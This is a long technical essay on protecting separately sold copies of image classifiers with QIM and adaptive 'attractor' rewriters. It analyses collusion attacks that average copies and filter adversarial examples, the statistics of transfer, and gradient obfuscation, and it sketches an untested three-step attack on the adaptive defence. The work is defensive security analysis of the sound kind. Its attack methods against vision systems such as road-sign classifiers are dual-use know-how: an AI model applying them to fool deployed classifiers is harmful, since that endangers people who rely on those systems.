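At 0.10 the change is visible and the choice of method hardly matters. The pattern makes sense because an attack that stops at the first success on a QIM copy usually stops beside an attractor. The attractors bring the boundary so close that DeepFool's average change fell from 0.556 to 0.0825 in Euclidean distance. The attacker's copy is therefore easier to fool than the original model, but a change this small rarely fools another copy. A larger change can carry the picture past the attractor and across the original model's boundary as well. People don't inspect road signs for faint alterations, so an attacker who puts a sticker on one has little reason to keep the change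 to a minimum. The DeepFool figure is therefore probably too favourable to the seller.

The boundary attack gave contradictory results in the two versions. In 2021, QIM raised the attack's replication rate on CIFAR-10 from 6.1% to 12.4%, but in 2023 the rate was lower with QIM than with independent training. The 2021 attack succeeded on only 11.9% of pictures on the attacker's QIM copy, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the attractors had blocked most searches, so that the few successes mostly came from elsewhere. The two versions used different software and settings for the attack, which may explain the change, since a defence that depends on misleading the search can perform quite differently when the search changes.

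### Averaging the copies and filtering the results

The collusion attack starts from r copies and has four steps.

1. For each picture, the attacker takes the mean of the copies' outputs, class by class, and treats the result as the output of a single model:

M̄(x) = (M₁(x) + M₂(x) + … + M_r(x)) / r

2. The attacker runs DeepFool on this combined model.

3. The attacker tries each result on every copy and keeps only those that fool all of them.

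4. The attacker presents the remaining examples to a fresh copy.

The first two steps amount to averaging, and the third is the all-copies filter.

DeepFool's way of finding the boundary explains why averaging helps. At each step, it treats the scores as if they changed at a constant rate and estimates the distance to every other class k:

distance to k = (score of the top class − score of k) / (rate at which the gap closes)

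DeepFool then moves the picture towards the class whose boundary seems nearest and repeats the calculation until the classifier's answer changes. Suppose the score for "yield" is 0.3 below the score for "stop", and the gap closes by 0.6 per unit of distance. The boundary with "yield" then seems to be 0.5 away. The score for "speed limit 50" is 0.5 below the score for "stop", but an attractor makes that gap close by 2.5 per unit, so its boundary seems to be only 0.2 away. DeepFool therefore moves the picture towards "speed limit 50" and ends up at the attractor.

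If an attacker averages ten copies and only one has this attractor, the attractor's contribution to the slope drops from 2.5 to 0.25. If nothing else affects that gap, the boundary with "speed limit 50" then seems to be 2.0 away. If all ten copies share the slope towards "yield", it stays at 0.6, so DeepFool now moves towards "yield", where a fresh copy is likely to have a boundary too. In practice the other nine copies have their own attractors, which partly cancel one another because they point in unrelated directions. Averaging weakens watermarks in the same way when pirates combine their pictures.

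Averaging alone can produce examples that fool very few copies. Suppose there are only two classes and three copies give "stop" scores of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.65 for an altered sign. The first copy's low score pulls the mean down to 0.45, so the combined model no longer reports "stop", but two of the three copies still do. The all-copies filter removes such cases. It also leaves the attacker with fewer examples, though someone who needs to alter only one road sign can discard most of them.

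### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of making the copies. In the first, the seller only trained each copy independently. In the second, the seller also applied the QIM rewriter to each copy. For both methods, they measured a fresh copy's failure rate on all of DeepFool's outputs and on only those that had passed the filter.

In both settings, the attack succeeded more often as the number of copies grew, but copies with attractors remained much harder to attack. In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks using ten copies succeeded about 70% of the time with independent training alone and about 10% of the time when attractors were added. They describe the attractors' influence as declining linearly with the number of copies, and they consider the defence adequate against a reasonably large number of colluders.

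The DeepFool results for one copy give a rough baseline. On CIFAR-10, 35.2% of adversarial examples replicated between independently trained copies, and 4.0% did so when the copies also had attractors. If those rates apply here, going from one copy to ten about doubled the attacker's success rate without attractors and multiplied it by two and a half with them. On the same assumption, the defence kept most of its relative advantage, since the attacker's success rate without attractors was roughly nine times the rate with them for one copy and seven times for ten.

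Whether 10% is acceptable depends on what the classifier is used for. It is much better than with identical copies, where an adversarial example that fools one copy fools them all. But if the sign is on a public road, many cars with different copies will pass it, and an attacker who doesn't mind which car is fooled needs to fool only one.

### Access to the parameters

DeepFool needs gradients, so Zhang and colleagues assumed white-box access. Their result is therefore an upper bound on what ordinary buyers could do. Colluders who relied on reconstructed parameters would probably do worse than the test indicates, because the reconstruction would be imperfect, especially for a surface full of narrow teeth.

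The assumption is less demanding if buyers can see scores, as they could in the 2021 version. The attacker can then estimate the gradients without reconstructing the parameters, by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 3,073 queries and covers all classes at once. Ten steps of DeepFool would need about 31,000 queries to each copy, far below the limit of a million. Because of the teeth of the QIM component, the changes would have to be very small and the scores precise, so a seller could make this harder by rounding the scores.

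The bound also doesn't cover a thief who obtains the model file. The rewriter's component is a separate module, and the program adds its output to the original model's. Someone who can read the file may be able to find and delete the module, leaving the original model without having to average any copies. If the tamper-resistant hardware or the seller's server fails to protect the file, a single copy may be more useful to the attacker than ten copies behind an interface.

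### Copies that share one original model

A more serious limitation is that the collusion test leaves out the case where all copies are rewritten from one trained model. Sellers would want to use rewriting this way because they would only have to train one model to supply every buyer. In both settings of the test, the seller trained every copy separately, at 3,800 seconds each, so the 10% figure applies only to copies that were both separately trained and rewritten.

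For a lone attacker, it made little difference whether the copies shared an original model. HopSkipJump's replication rate on CIFAR-10 was 2.5% for QIM copies in both cases, and DeepFool's was 4.1% with a shared model and 4.0% with separate ones. The original model has little effect as long as the attractors catch nearly every search.

Averaging weakens the attractors, however, and the spread-spectrum results suggest what may happen then, because with that rewriter the original model determines much of the attack's search. When spread-spectrum copies shared an original model, 47.7% of HopSkipJump examples on CIFAR-10 replicated, but only 4.5% did when the seller had also trained each copy separately. Colluders with enough QIM copies of one model may get results closer to the shared-model case, since their average approaches a model that is also inside the victim's copy. With separately trained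 models, the average only approaches what those models have in common. Collusion is therefore likely to be worse for the seller when the copies share one original model than it was in the test, perhaps by a wide margin.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors*, comes closer to that case. Zhang and colleagues define the copies as made by rewriting a model without retraining it, and they report that the success of the same averaging attack rises linearly with the number of copies. They also adapted the boundary attack so that the picture must fool every colluding copy at each step. This applies the all-copies filter during the search and requires only labels. The adapted attack's success against the fixed QIM rewriter also rose linearly, in tests with up to ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB. Colluders can therefore gain from extra copies even when the seller hides both the parameters and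 the scores.

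## Why each further copy helps the attacker

Extra copies help colluders in two ways. Averaging changes where the search for an adversarial example goes, and the all-copies filter changes which results the attacker keeps. Zhang and colleagues measured the combined effect and found that the success rate rises roughly linearly with the number of copies. Each effect can also be described separately with a simple formula, but these formulas are illustrations rather than published results, and most of the numbers in them are assumptions.

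### Averaging and the shared gradient

An attacker who follows the mean output of several copies also follows the mean of their gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For a given picture, write the gradient of copy i as

g + e_i

where g is the part that all copies share and e_i is the part specific to copy i. Suppose the specific parts point in unrelated directions and have an average squared length of σ². Averaging n copies leaves g as it is but reduces the average squared length of the specific part to σ²/n. This is the same arithmetic as for pirates who average watermarked pictures.

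The fresh copy has the gradient g + e_v, with its own specific part. If you multiply the two gradients position by position and add up the products, everything nearly cancels except g with itself, which gives |g|². Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, here called the alignment:

alignment ≈ |g|² / (√(|g|² + σ²/n) × √(|g|² + σ²))

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains why this cosine is a good measure of transfer. For a small step, the rise in a network's error is proportional to the length of the step, the size of the gradient and the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. An attacker who knows the victim's gradient can move along it, which gives a cosine of 1. An attacker who follows another model's gradient gets that rise multiplied by the cosine between the two gradients, so at a cosine of 0.20 the picture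 has to change five times as much for the same effect.

The table assumes σ² = 4|g|², which makes the specific part of each gradient twice as long as the shared part.

| Copies averaged | Alignment with a fresh copy | Change needed for the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 times |
| 4 | 0.32 | 3.2 times |
| 16 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| No limit | 0.45 | 2.2 times |

The first three extra copies add 0.12, and the next twelve add only 0.08. The alignment can never exceed

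|g| / √(|g|² + σ²)

because extra copies remove only the attackers' own specific parts. The victim's stays where it is. Even a thief who had stolen the original model, and so knew g exactly, would do no better than 0.45 by this measure. The ceiling therefore depends on how much of the original model's gradient survives in the victim's copy. It is also the square root of the alignment between two single copies, so a seller can estimate it before selling anything.

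Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of QIM copies are almost unrelated. Suppose their average alignment is 0.01. Sixteen copies then raise the alignment to 0.04 and a hundred raise it to 0.07, with a ceiling of 0.10. With one copy, the alignment is below the 0.02 or so that random directions reach by chance, but with sixteen it is about twice that.

The formula has two weaknesses here. It assumes that gradients stay the same along the whole step, which describes a QIM copy poorly because its slopes reverse at every tooth. It also gives the attack's alignment rather than its success rate. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the colluders' averaged boundary may have gone in a good direction but not far enough to evade the victim's copy.

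Experiments with ordinary networks show diminishing returns. *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports that examples made on combinations of ResNet-20 image classifiers transferred better as the combination gained members, but that the improvement slowed. For separately trained models, *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives a bound on transfer error that tightens with more models and with less dependence among them.

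### Filtering and the chance on a fresh copy

The all-copies filter selects examples without changing them. It works because some examples are more likely than others to fool a random copy, and each test removes mostly the less likely ones.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates. A hundred are strong, each with a 50% chance of fooling any given copy, and the other 9,900 each have a 2% chance. About 248 candidates fool the first copy, 50 of them strong, and their average chance of fooling a new copy is 12%. About 29 of these also fool a second copy, 25 of them strong, and the average chance rises to 43%. Nearly all the candidates that also fool a third copy are strong, so the average is just under 50%. More copies can't raise it above 50%, because no candidate has a better chance than that.

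In general, let p be the chance that a particular example fools a random copy, and let E[ ] stand for the average over the attacker's pool of candidates. If the seller makes the copies from independent seeds, an example with chance p fools n copies with probability pⁿ and also fools a fresh one with probability pⁿ⁺¹. Among the examples that have fooled n copies, the success rate on a fresh copy is therefore

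E[pⁿ⁺¹] / E[pⁿ]

This rate never falls as n grows. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that (E[XY])² is at most E[X²] × E[Y²]. Taking X as p to the power (n−1)/2 and Y as p to the power (n+1)/2 gives

(E[pⁿ])² ≤ E[pⁿ⁻¹] × E[pⁿ⁺¹]

Dividing both sides by E[pⁿ⁻¹] × E[pⁿ] gives

E[pⁿ] / E[pⁿ⁻¹] ≤ E[pⁿ⁺¹] / E[pⁿ]

The left side is the success rate after n − 1 copies, and the right side is the rate after n. If every example has the same p, the two sides are equal, so the filter does not raise the success rate.

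Software engineers encountered this effect long before research on adversarial examples began. In multiversion programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions won't fail together. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that such versions do not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, attributed this to some inputs being hard for every team. If p is the chance that a random version fails on a given input, two versions fail together with probability E[p²], which is larger than the E[p] × E[p] expected under independence whenever p varies across inputs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a model by Nicola and Goyal in which several versions protect a system well only if their failures are loosely correlated. Colluding attackers look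 for the inputs on which several copies fail together.

### How much the chances vary

The filter helps only to the extent that p varies. Katzir and Elovici (2021) measured this variation for independently trained networks in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 pictures. They then trained 100 more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights, and counted how many of these networks each example fooled.

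The share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02 on average among examples made from the same picture. So whether an attack transferred depended much more on the original picture than on how the attacker altered it.

Testing a pool of examples on one more copy and keeping those that fool it raises the average chance of success from m to m + v/m, where v is the variance of p. If m is 20%, the chance rises to 36% when the standard deviation is 0.18, but only to 20.2% when it is 0.02. An attacker who can choose among a thousand road signs gains a lot from this filter, while one who has to alter a particular sign gains almost nothing, at least if copies behave like these digit networks. Rewritten copies may well behave differently, because one alteration of a picture can end up beside an attractor while another crosses the original model's boundary.

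### A worked example and its cost

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies. It has two parameters, a and b, and with it the rate after n copies becomes

(a + n) / (a + b + n)

With a = 0.1 and b = 29, nearly all candidates have a p close to zero, and a few have a much higher p. The rate after one copy is 3.7%, which matches the boundary attack's replication rate between QIM copies on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the share of examples fooling the first copy that also fool all the others.

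| Copies in the filter | Success rate on a fresh copy | Share of first-copy examples that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | all |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 12% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 8 | 22% | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 16 | 36% | 1 in 170 billion |
| 40 | 58% | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

The second column looks good for the attacker, although 58% may not be enough for a cautious one. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone who wants to walk through an airport undetected by its face recognition system, and who would not accept even a 20% risk of failure. With these parameters, reducing the risk to 20% takes 116 copies.

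These rates depend heavily on the assumed distribution. With a = 1 and b = 52, the rate is again 3.7% with one copy, but it rises only to 15% with eight and 44% with forty. The single-copy rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous collusion will be.

The attacker's main obstacle is that only about 1.5 in ten million of the examples that fool the first copy fool all eight, as the last column shows. If the attacker starts with 10,000 examples that fool one copy, about 365 also fool a second, 25 a third and 2 a fourth. Finding examples on one copy and then checking them on the rest is therefore impractical with more than a handful of copies. The attacker has to search on all the copies together, by averaging them or by requiring every step of the search to fool all of them.

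A joint search breaks the formula's most important assumption, that the pool of candidates stays the same as n grows. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument compares one pool before and after a further test. If the attacker runs a new search for each number of copies, each search produces a new pool, and the argument doesn't rule out a later pool being worse. Averaging probably makes later pools better, because it steers the search towards boundaries that the copies share, where p is high, but only experiments can confirm this.

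The formula also assumes that the victim's copy comes from the same process as the colluders' copies, with a seed unrelated to theirs. The formula still holds when all the copies contain the same original model, because each example's p includes that model's influence. But a seller who coordinated the seeds could break the assumption by placing each copy's attractors based on where the other copies' attractors are.

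### Two published simulations

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang and colleagues simulated collusion in two ways without running a classifier. Their first model treats each attempt at an attack as having a certain effectiveness against each copy:

C_i = ηO + (1 − η)R_i

O is a random number that represents the original model and is the same for every copy. R_i represents the rewriter and is different for each copy. Both come from a standard normal distribution, and the constant η sets their relative weight. An attempt fools copy i if C_i exceeds a threshold t. The simulation draws many attempts, keeps those that exceed t on every colluding copy, and counts how many of these also exceed t on the victim's copy.

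The second mathematical model represents adversarial regions as spheres. The original classifier has spheres with random centres and radii, and each copy has these spheres plus its own, which represent its attractors. Colluders pick a random point that lies inside at least one sphere from each of their copies, and the attack succeeds if the point is also inside one of the victim's spheres.

Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters so that both simulations started at the success rate they had measured for one copy. They then compared the results with the averaging attack on real QIM copies. The sphere model followed the measured curve, which was nearly straight. The normal model gave much higher success rates for small numbers of copies and then seemed to level off below 20%. Beyond 17 copies, attempts that fooled every copy became increasingly hard to find.

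They suggested that the normal model's estimates were too high because real attacks find only a small part of all adversarial examples. An attack that follows an objective function is much faster than random sampling, but it keeps returning to similar regions. They also took the levelling-off as a sign that a better rewriter could hold collusion to less than linear growth, and later designed a defence that levelled off at around 15% in their tests.

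### Where the formulas and the simulations disagree

Both simulations are special cases of the filter formula, each with its own distribution of p. In the normal model, an attempt with a given O has

p = Φ((ηO − t) / (1 − η))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A large enough O makes p as close to 1 as you like, and a normal distribution has no upper limit. So the success rate doesn't really converge below 20%. With enough copies and enough attempts it would approach 100%, though very slowly, because such large values of O are so rare. A simulation with a finite list of attempts can still level off, since some attempt on the list has the largest p and the rate can hardly rise above it.

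The figure of 17 copies is also hard to explain. Among attempts that fool the first copy, the share that fool all the others too is the product of the success rates at each later copy. If each rate is below 20%, that share is at most 0.2¹⁶, or about seven in a trillion, for 17 copies. Even a billion first-copy successes would leave fewer than one survivor, on average, by the fourteenth copy. Either the simulation used an enormous number of attempts or it calculated a slightly different rate. Running out of examples is a real problem in either case, and the formula suggests that it should begin sooner.

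The sphere model raises a different difficulty, because the filter formula predicts that its success rate will jump suddenly rather than rise in a straight line. Suppose the original model's spheres cover 0.022% of the space and each copy's attractors cover a random 3% of the rest. The success rate is then 3.7% with one copy, 22% with two, 89% with three and over 99% with four. Each further copy removes 97% of the points that lie only in attractors but none of those in the original model's spheres, so the points in the spheres soon make up most of what is left. If the original model's share is more than fifty times smaller, and the attractors are slightly larger to keep the one-copy rate at 3.7%, the jump comes only a copy or two later. The published simulation must differ from this calculation somewhere, perhaps in how it sampled the points.

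The calculation also shows that the seller must trade off protection against a lone attacker and protection against colluders. The less the attractors of different copies overlap, the less a lone attacker can do, but the faster the filter finds the errors that all the copies share. If no two copies' attractors overlap, any example that fools two copies must exploit an error in the original model and will fool every copy. Attractors that appear in many copies would mislead colluders for longer, but they would also help a lone attacker.

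Real attacks on QIM copies don't show such a jump, probably because they never sample the shared regions evenly. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to examine which component was responsible when an attack lowered the score of the correct class. The successful attacks formed two clusters with little between them, so the drop usually came almost entirely from either the attractors or the original model. That supports the sphere model's separate regions over the normal model's blend. With eight copies instead of one, the attractors' contribution in the larger cluster fell only moderately. Averaging seems to reduce the attractors' influence on the search a little with each copy, which would produce a gradual rise.

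Zhang and colleagues expect the success rate to reach 100% with enough copies, but how far it will rise is uncertain. For copies that were both separately trained and rewritten, their earlier experiments suggest a rate of about 4% with one copy and 10% with ten. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% at about 145 copies. A curve of the filter formula's form, with a = 4.4 and b = 129.6, fits the same points but reaches only 54% at 145 copies. At 20 copies, the line gives 17% and the curve 16%, so an experiment would need many more than 20 copies to tell them apart.

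## A defence that varies its strength with the input

When an attractor's weight is fixed, colluders gain an advantage from each extra copy. Zhang and colleagues designed adaptive attractors, whose weight depends on the picture, to remove that advantage. Ideally, the colluders' success rate would be the same however many copies they held. The work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the March 2026 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

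### What changes with eight copies

The design is based on the two clusters in the score-shift measurements. In the larger cluster, the attractors account for nearly all of the fall in the correct class's score, while in the smaller one neither component's score changes much. Zhang and colleagues infer that the pictures in the smaller cluster started close to the decision boundary, where an attack is more likely to affect the original model.

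The team calls the drop in the attractors' contribution with eight copies "not large but still obvious". In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that, as colluders are added, the original model influences the examples more than the attractors do. The measurements support the milder claim that the attractors still dominate at eight copies, but less than they do with fewer copies.

This led the team to two changes in the design. Attractors should have more weight near the original model's decision boundary, which an attack could otherwise cross. They can also have more weight far from it, where the model's answer is confident enough that a strong attractor won't change it.

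### The U-shaped weight

An adaptive copy adds the two lists of scores as before, but multiplies the second by a weight α that the copy recalculates for every picture:

M_i(x) = (M(x) + αA_i(x)) / ‖M(x) + αA_i(x)‖₁

The weight α depends mainly on the gap g, between 0 and 1, that separates the original model's two highest scores. The weight is high when g is near 0 or 1 and almost zero when g is near the middle of that range.

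At the right end, where the original model is confident, the copy first calculates

μ = g / (max A_i(x) − min A_i(x))

The denominator is the difference between the attractor component's highest and lowest scores for this picture. The original answer is most at risk when its class gets the lowest of these scores and the runner-up gets the highest. A weight of μ would then produce a tie. The copy uses a slightly smaller weight, α = μ(1 − ε), where ε is a very small number, so the original answer never changes.

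Suppose the original model scores a sign 0.96 for "stop", 0.03 for "yield" and 0.01 for "speed limit 50", and the attractor component scores it 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30. The gap between the original model's top two scores is 0.93 and the component's range is 0.60, so μ is 1.55. With ε at 0.01, the weight is 1.53. The weighted sums are 1.113, 1.104 and 0.470, so the copy still reports "stop", by a margin of 0.009.

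No such guarantee applies at the left end. Zhang and colleagues set the weight there by experiment, using the CIFAR-10 training pictures with a gap below 0.2. They split these into two groups, with gaps from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and gave each group the largest weight that lowered accuracy on the selected pictures by 0.5%.

A sign might have original scores of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, with a gap of only 0.06 between the top two. If the weight is 0.2, adding the same attractor component gives sums of 0.48, 0.54 and 0.20, so the answer changes to "yield". Another buyer's component might give 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The sums are then 0.56, 0.44 and 0.20, and that buyer's copy outputs "stop". The two copies give different answers for the same picture, as the seller intends.

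The table compares these two signs with one in the middle of the curve, using the first attractor component throughout. The weights in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Original scores (stop, yield, speed limit 50) | Gap | Weight | Sums in the copy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 1.113, 1.104, 0.470 | stop |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.701, 0.207, 0.103 | stop |
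| 0.46, 0.40, 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.480, 0.540, 0.200 | yield |

### A lead that never reaches zero

The rule for confident pictures produces a particular kind of trap. Let r measure how far the attractors favour the runner-up over the leading class:

r = (A_second − A_first) / (max A_i − min A_i)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and it rises as the picture approaches one of the runner-up's attractors. Substituting the weight into the sums gives the leading class's lead in the copy, before the final division:

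lead = g × (1 − (1 − ε)r)

For a picture with a gap of 0.93 and an ε of 0.01, the lead is 0.93 when r is 0, 0.47 when r is 0.5 and 0.009 when r is 1. An attack that follows the slope therefore shrinks the lead by 99% and seems almost finished, but the last 1% remains as long as the original model stays confident.

A fixed attractor can change the classifier's decision if it is strong enough, which is why DeepFool needed such small changes on the earlier QIM copies. Under the new rule, an attractor near a confidently classified picture cannot create an error there. Adaptive weights therefore remove some errors, namely those that the fixed rewriter had added.

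Zhang and colleagues expect a further benefit from the changing weight. Most attacks proceed in small steps. Each step changes the gap, which changes the weight and therefore the slope that the next step follows. The attack may then keep changing direction without making progress until it runs out of steps.

### Accuracy and attacks with one copy

On CIFAR-10, adaptive copies were right 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for fixed-weight copies, so the rewriter lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.8. On GTSRB, adaptive copies were right 95.4% of the time, only 0.1 points more than fixed-weight copies.

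That loss is still higher than expected from the design. No answers should change on the right of the curve, and on the left they should change for at most 0.5% of a selected group of pictures, so the loss over all pictures should be below half a percentage point. The limit comes from training pictures and may not hold for new ones, or the weights in the middle may be larger than the description suggests.

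Zhang and colleagues then repeated the three hard-label attacks from the earlier paper, counting only adversarial examples within a Euclidean distance of 1.0 of the original picture. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for copies that share one original model. The last two rows give the share of pictures for which a lone attacker fools both copies, calculated by multiplying the success rate on the attacker's own copy by the replication rate.

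| CIFAR-10 | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on own copy, fixed weight | 59.1% | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| Success on own copy, adaptive weight | 28.8% | 44.3% | 25.6% |
| Replication rate, fixed weight | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Replication rate, adaptive weight | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Both copies fooled, fixed weight | 2.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Both copies fooled, adaptive weight | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

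Most of the improvement came from the attacker's own copy. The replication rate of HopSkipJump didn't change, and only GeoDA's fell by much. On GTSRB, all three rates fell, to 0.4% for the boundary attack, 0.2% for HopSkipJump and 2.0% for GeoDA.

The lower success on the attacker's own copy fits the lead formula. These attacks receive only labels, so they cannot detect a near-tie, but they can no longer find an error very close to a confidently classified picture. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump start from an image that the copy already mislabels, so they fail when they do not get within the limit of 1.0. An attacker with more queries or a more visible sticker would fail less often.

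Training each model separately before rewriting it made almost no difference to adaptive copies. GeoDA's replication rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.2% with separate training and 4.3% without. With fixed weights, separate training had cut the rate by about two fifths. The seller can therefore make every copy from one original model and lose very little protection against a lone attacker.

### Forty copies with scores, ten with labels

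Zhang and colleagues first tested collusion with the same averaging attack as before, again assuming that the colluders have reconstructed their copies' parameters. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 levelled off at around 15%, even with forty copies. The straight line through the earlier fixed-weight results reaches 30% at forty copies, so the adaptive weights would halve the risk. The comparison is rough because the seller in the earlier test also trained every copy separately.

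The score shifts are consistent with the plateau. Fewer attacks succeeded, and in the successful ones, the attractors produced most of the score change, with peaks at about 0.5 and 1.0. Zhang and colleagues match these peaks to the two ends of the U. The peaks stayed in place when the number of colluding copies rose from one to eight, so averaging no longer shifted the attack towards the original model as it had with fixed weights.

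If the 15% counts only examples that passed the all-copies filter, it is surprisingly low, because an example that had fooled forty copies would then fail on the next one 85% of the time. Screening a fixed pool of examples would almost never produce this result, since an example with a 15% chance of fooling each copy would fool all forty about once in 10³³ attempts. A search can produce it by overfitting, which here means adjusting the 3,072 pixel values to suit the particular forty copies used in the search.

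Colluders can respond to overfitting by searching on thirty copies and using ten others to filter the results. Suppose a tenth of the results each have a 90% chance of fooling a random copy, and the rest just under 7%. The average chance is 15%, but it rises to 57% among results that fool a single withheld copy. If every result has the same 15% chance, withholding copies gains nothing. The published attack filters its results on the same copies it searched, so the plateau does not show which case applies.

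The second test used the adapted boundary attack, in which every step must fool all the colluding copies. This attack needs only labels and is closer to what ordinary buyers could do. As copies were added, its success rate rose much more slowly against adaptive weights than against fixed ones. But the attack could not handle many copies. The test stopped at ten for CIFAR-10 and eight for GTSRB, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the rate was levelling off or still rising slowly.

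A calculation suggests why the attack becomes so slow. If a random step keeps one copy fooled half the time and the copies respond independently, a step keeps ten copies fooled once in 1,024 attempts. Real copies agree more often than independent ones would, but each added copy still increases the number of attempts needed. The evidence for the 15% plateau comes from one attack on one collection of pictures, and for buyers who see only labels, the evidence covers at most ten copies.

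### Hidden gradients or fewer errors

Researchers have learned to distrust defences that mislead an attacker's search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one year of a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. These seven had not removed the models' errors, and attacks that worked around the bad gradients defeated six of them completely and the other partly.

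Attractors also look like a case of gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues include defences made of ordinary differentiable operations if following the gradient doesn't lead to the greatest error overall, and attractors are designed to have this effect. Their inventors, Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), disagree in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*. They argue that gradient obfuscation prevents an attacker from computing a gradient, whereas attractors provide one that is smooth almost everywhere and points towards the attractor, but this definition of obfuscation is too narrow.

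Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs: a single-step attack does better than a many-step one, an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does, attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, and allowing a larger change doesn't help the attack.

The 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, on single models with fixed QIM attractors, show two of these signs for handwritten digits. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small random steps, fooled the protected model in 21.1% of cases, while an attack that repeatedly followed the true gradient succeeded in only 6.9%. Three attacks with no limit on how much they could change the image succeeded in 6.2%, 12.9% and 4.5% of cases, although each had reached 100% on the unprotected model. On CIFAR-10 the signs mostly disappear, since the gradient attack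 succeeded more often than SPSA (94.6% against 77.7%) and two of the three unlimited attacks reached 100%. Passing such checks doesn't clear a defence, because the five signs miss some cases, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Hidden gradients are a less serious flaw here than in an ordinary defence, because the seller never claimed to have removed the original model's errors. But the defence works only if colluders have no other way to find the errors that all copies share.

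The 2020 paper presents evidence for two such ways. The first is to smooth the gradient by averaging it over nearby pictures and earlier steps. The experiment used a detector that flags pictures close to an attractor, so an attack that escapes detection has probably avoided the attractors. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient attack escaped detection 0.1% of the time and the smoothed attack 24.3%. Colluders could smooth over nearby pictures and average over copies at the same time.

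The second is to make the adversarial examples on a substitute model that has no attractors. Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes with the victim's architecture on a similar public image dataset. The repeated gradient attack then succeeded 62.9% of the time against an unprotected CIFAR-10 model and 59.0% against one with spread-spectrum attractors. The attractors made little difference because the search ran on the substitute, which had none. Adaptive weights would not obviously help, since they also work by misleading a search on the copy.

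### An attacker who knows the curve

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that attacks must be tuned by hand to each defence. Withstanding a standard set of attacks, however long, is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

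The tests of adaptive attractors use attacks that predate the U-shaped weight. In one remark of the preprint, Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who deliberately avoids attractors, but they do not test such an attack. They expect it to circle in the middle of the U, where the attractors are weak, and never cross the decision boundary.

The middle of the U may help the attacker more than this suggests. When the weight is close to zero, a copy's scores and slopes are nearly those of the original model, so a colluder has little need to average copies. Zhang and colleagues made a similar argument in the 2020 paper. To criticise a rival defence, they constructed a model that gives its decoy component almost no weight on ordinary pictures, and concluded that an attack on this model would follow the classifier's own gradient and find the classifier's own errors. They also called it a poor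 choice to vary the weight with the strength of the watermark. The adaptive weight varies mainly with the classifier's confidence, but the same reasoning applies wherever it approaches zero.

An attacker who knows the curve could use this in three steps.

1. Move the picture into the middle of the U, for instance by adding noise or blending in another picture, until the gap between the top two scores is about 0.5.
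2. Measure the slopes there, which are close to the original model's.
3. Take one long step along them, across the narrow band where the gap is below 0.2 and well into another class.

This attack doesn't measure slopes near the boundary, so the attractors there have little effect on it. If the attack ends where the original model is wrong with a gap above 0.2, every copy should give the same wrong answer. The weight in that region is close to zero or too small to overturn the original model's answer, and the rule protects that answer whether or not it is correct.

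The extra change might be small. On an unprotected CIFAR-10 model, DeepFool needs an average change of 0.556 to reach the boundary, which for a typical confident picture closes a gap of about 0.9 between the original class and the new one. At the same rate, giving the new class a lead of 0.2 would take a further 0.12. The total of 0.68 is within the limit of 1.0 that Zhang and colleagues set. Colluders with hard-label access can't see the gap, but they can stop the boundary attack before it reaches the smallest possible change and check that the label stays wrong when they add a little random noise.

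This attack is untested, and it could be difficult to get a confident picture into the middle of the U without changing it too much. The unexplained loss of accuracy also suggests that real copies sometimes disagree with the original model outside the narrow band, in which case a confident error would not fool every copy. But the attack needs only one copy and a slightly larger change, so the 15% plateau is little evidence of how it would perform.

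## Leaked versions screened by a filter

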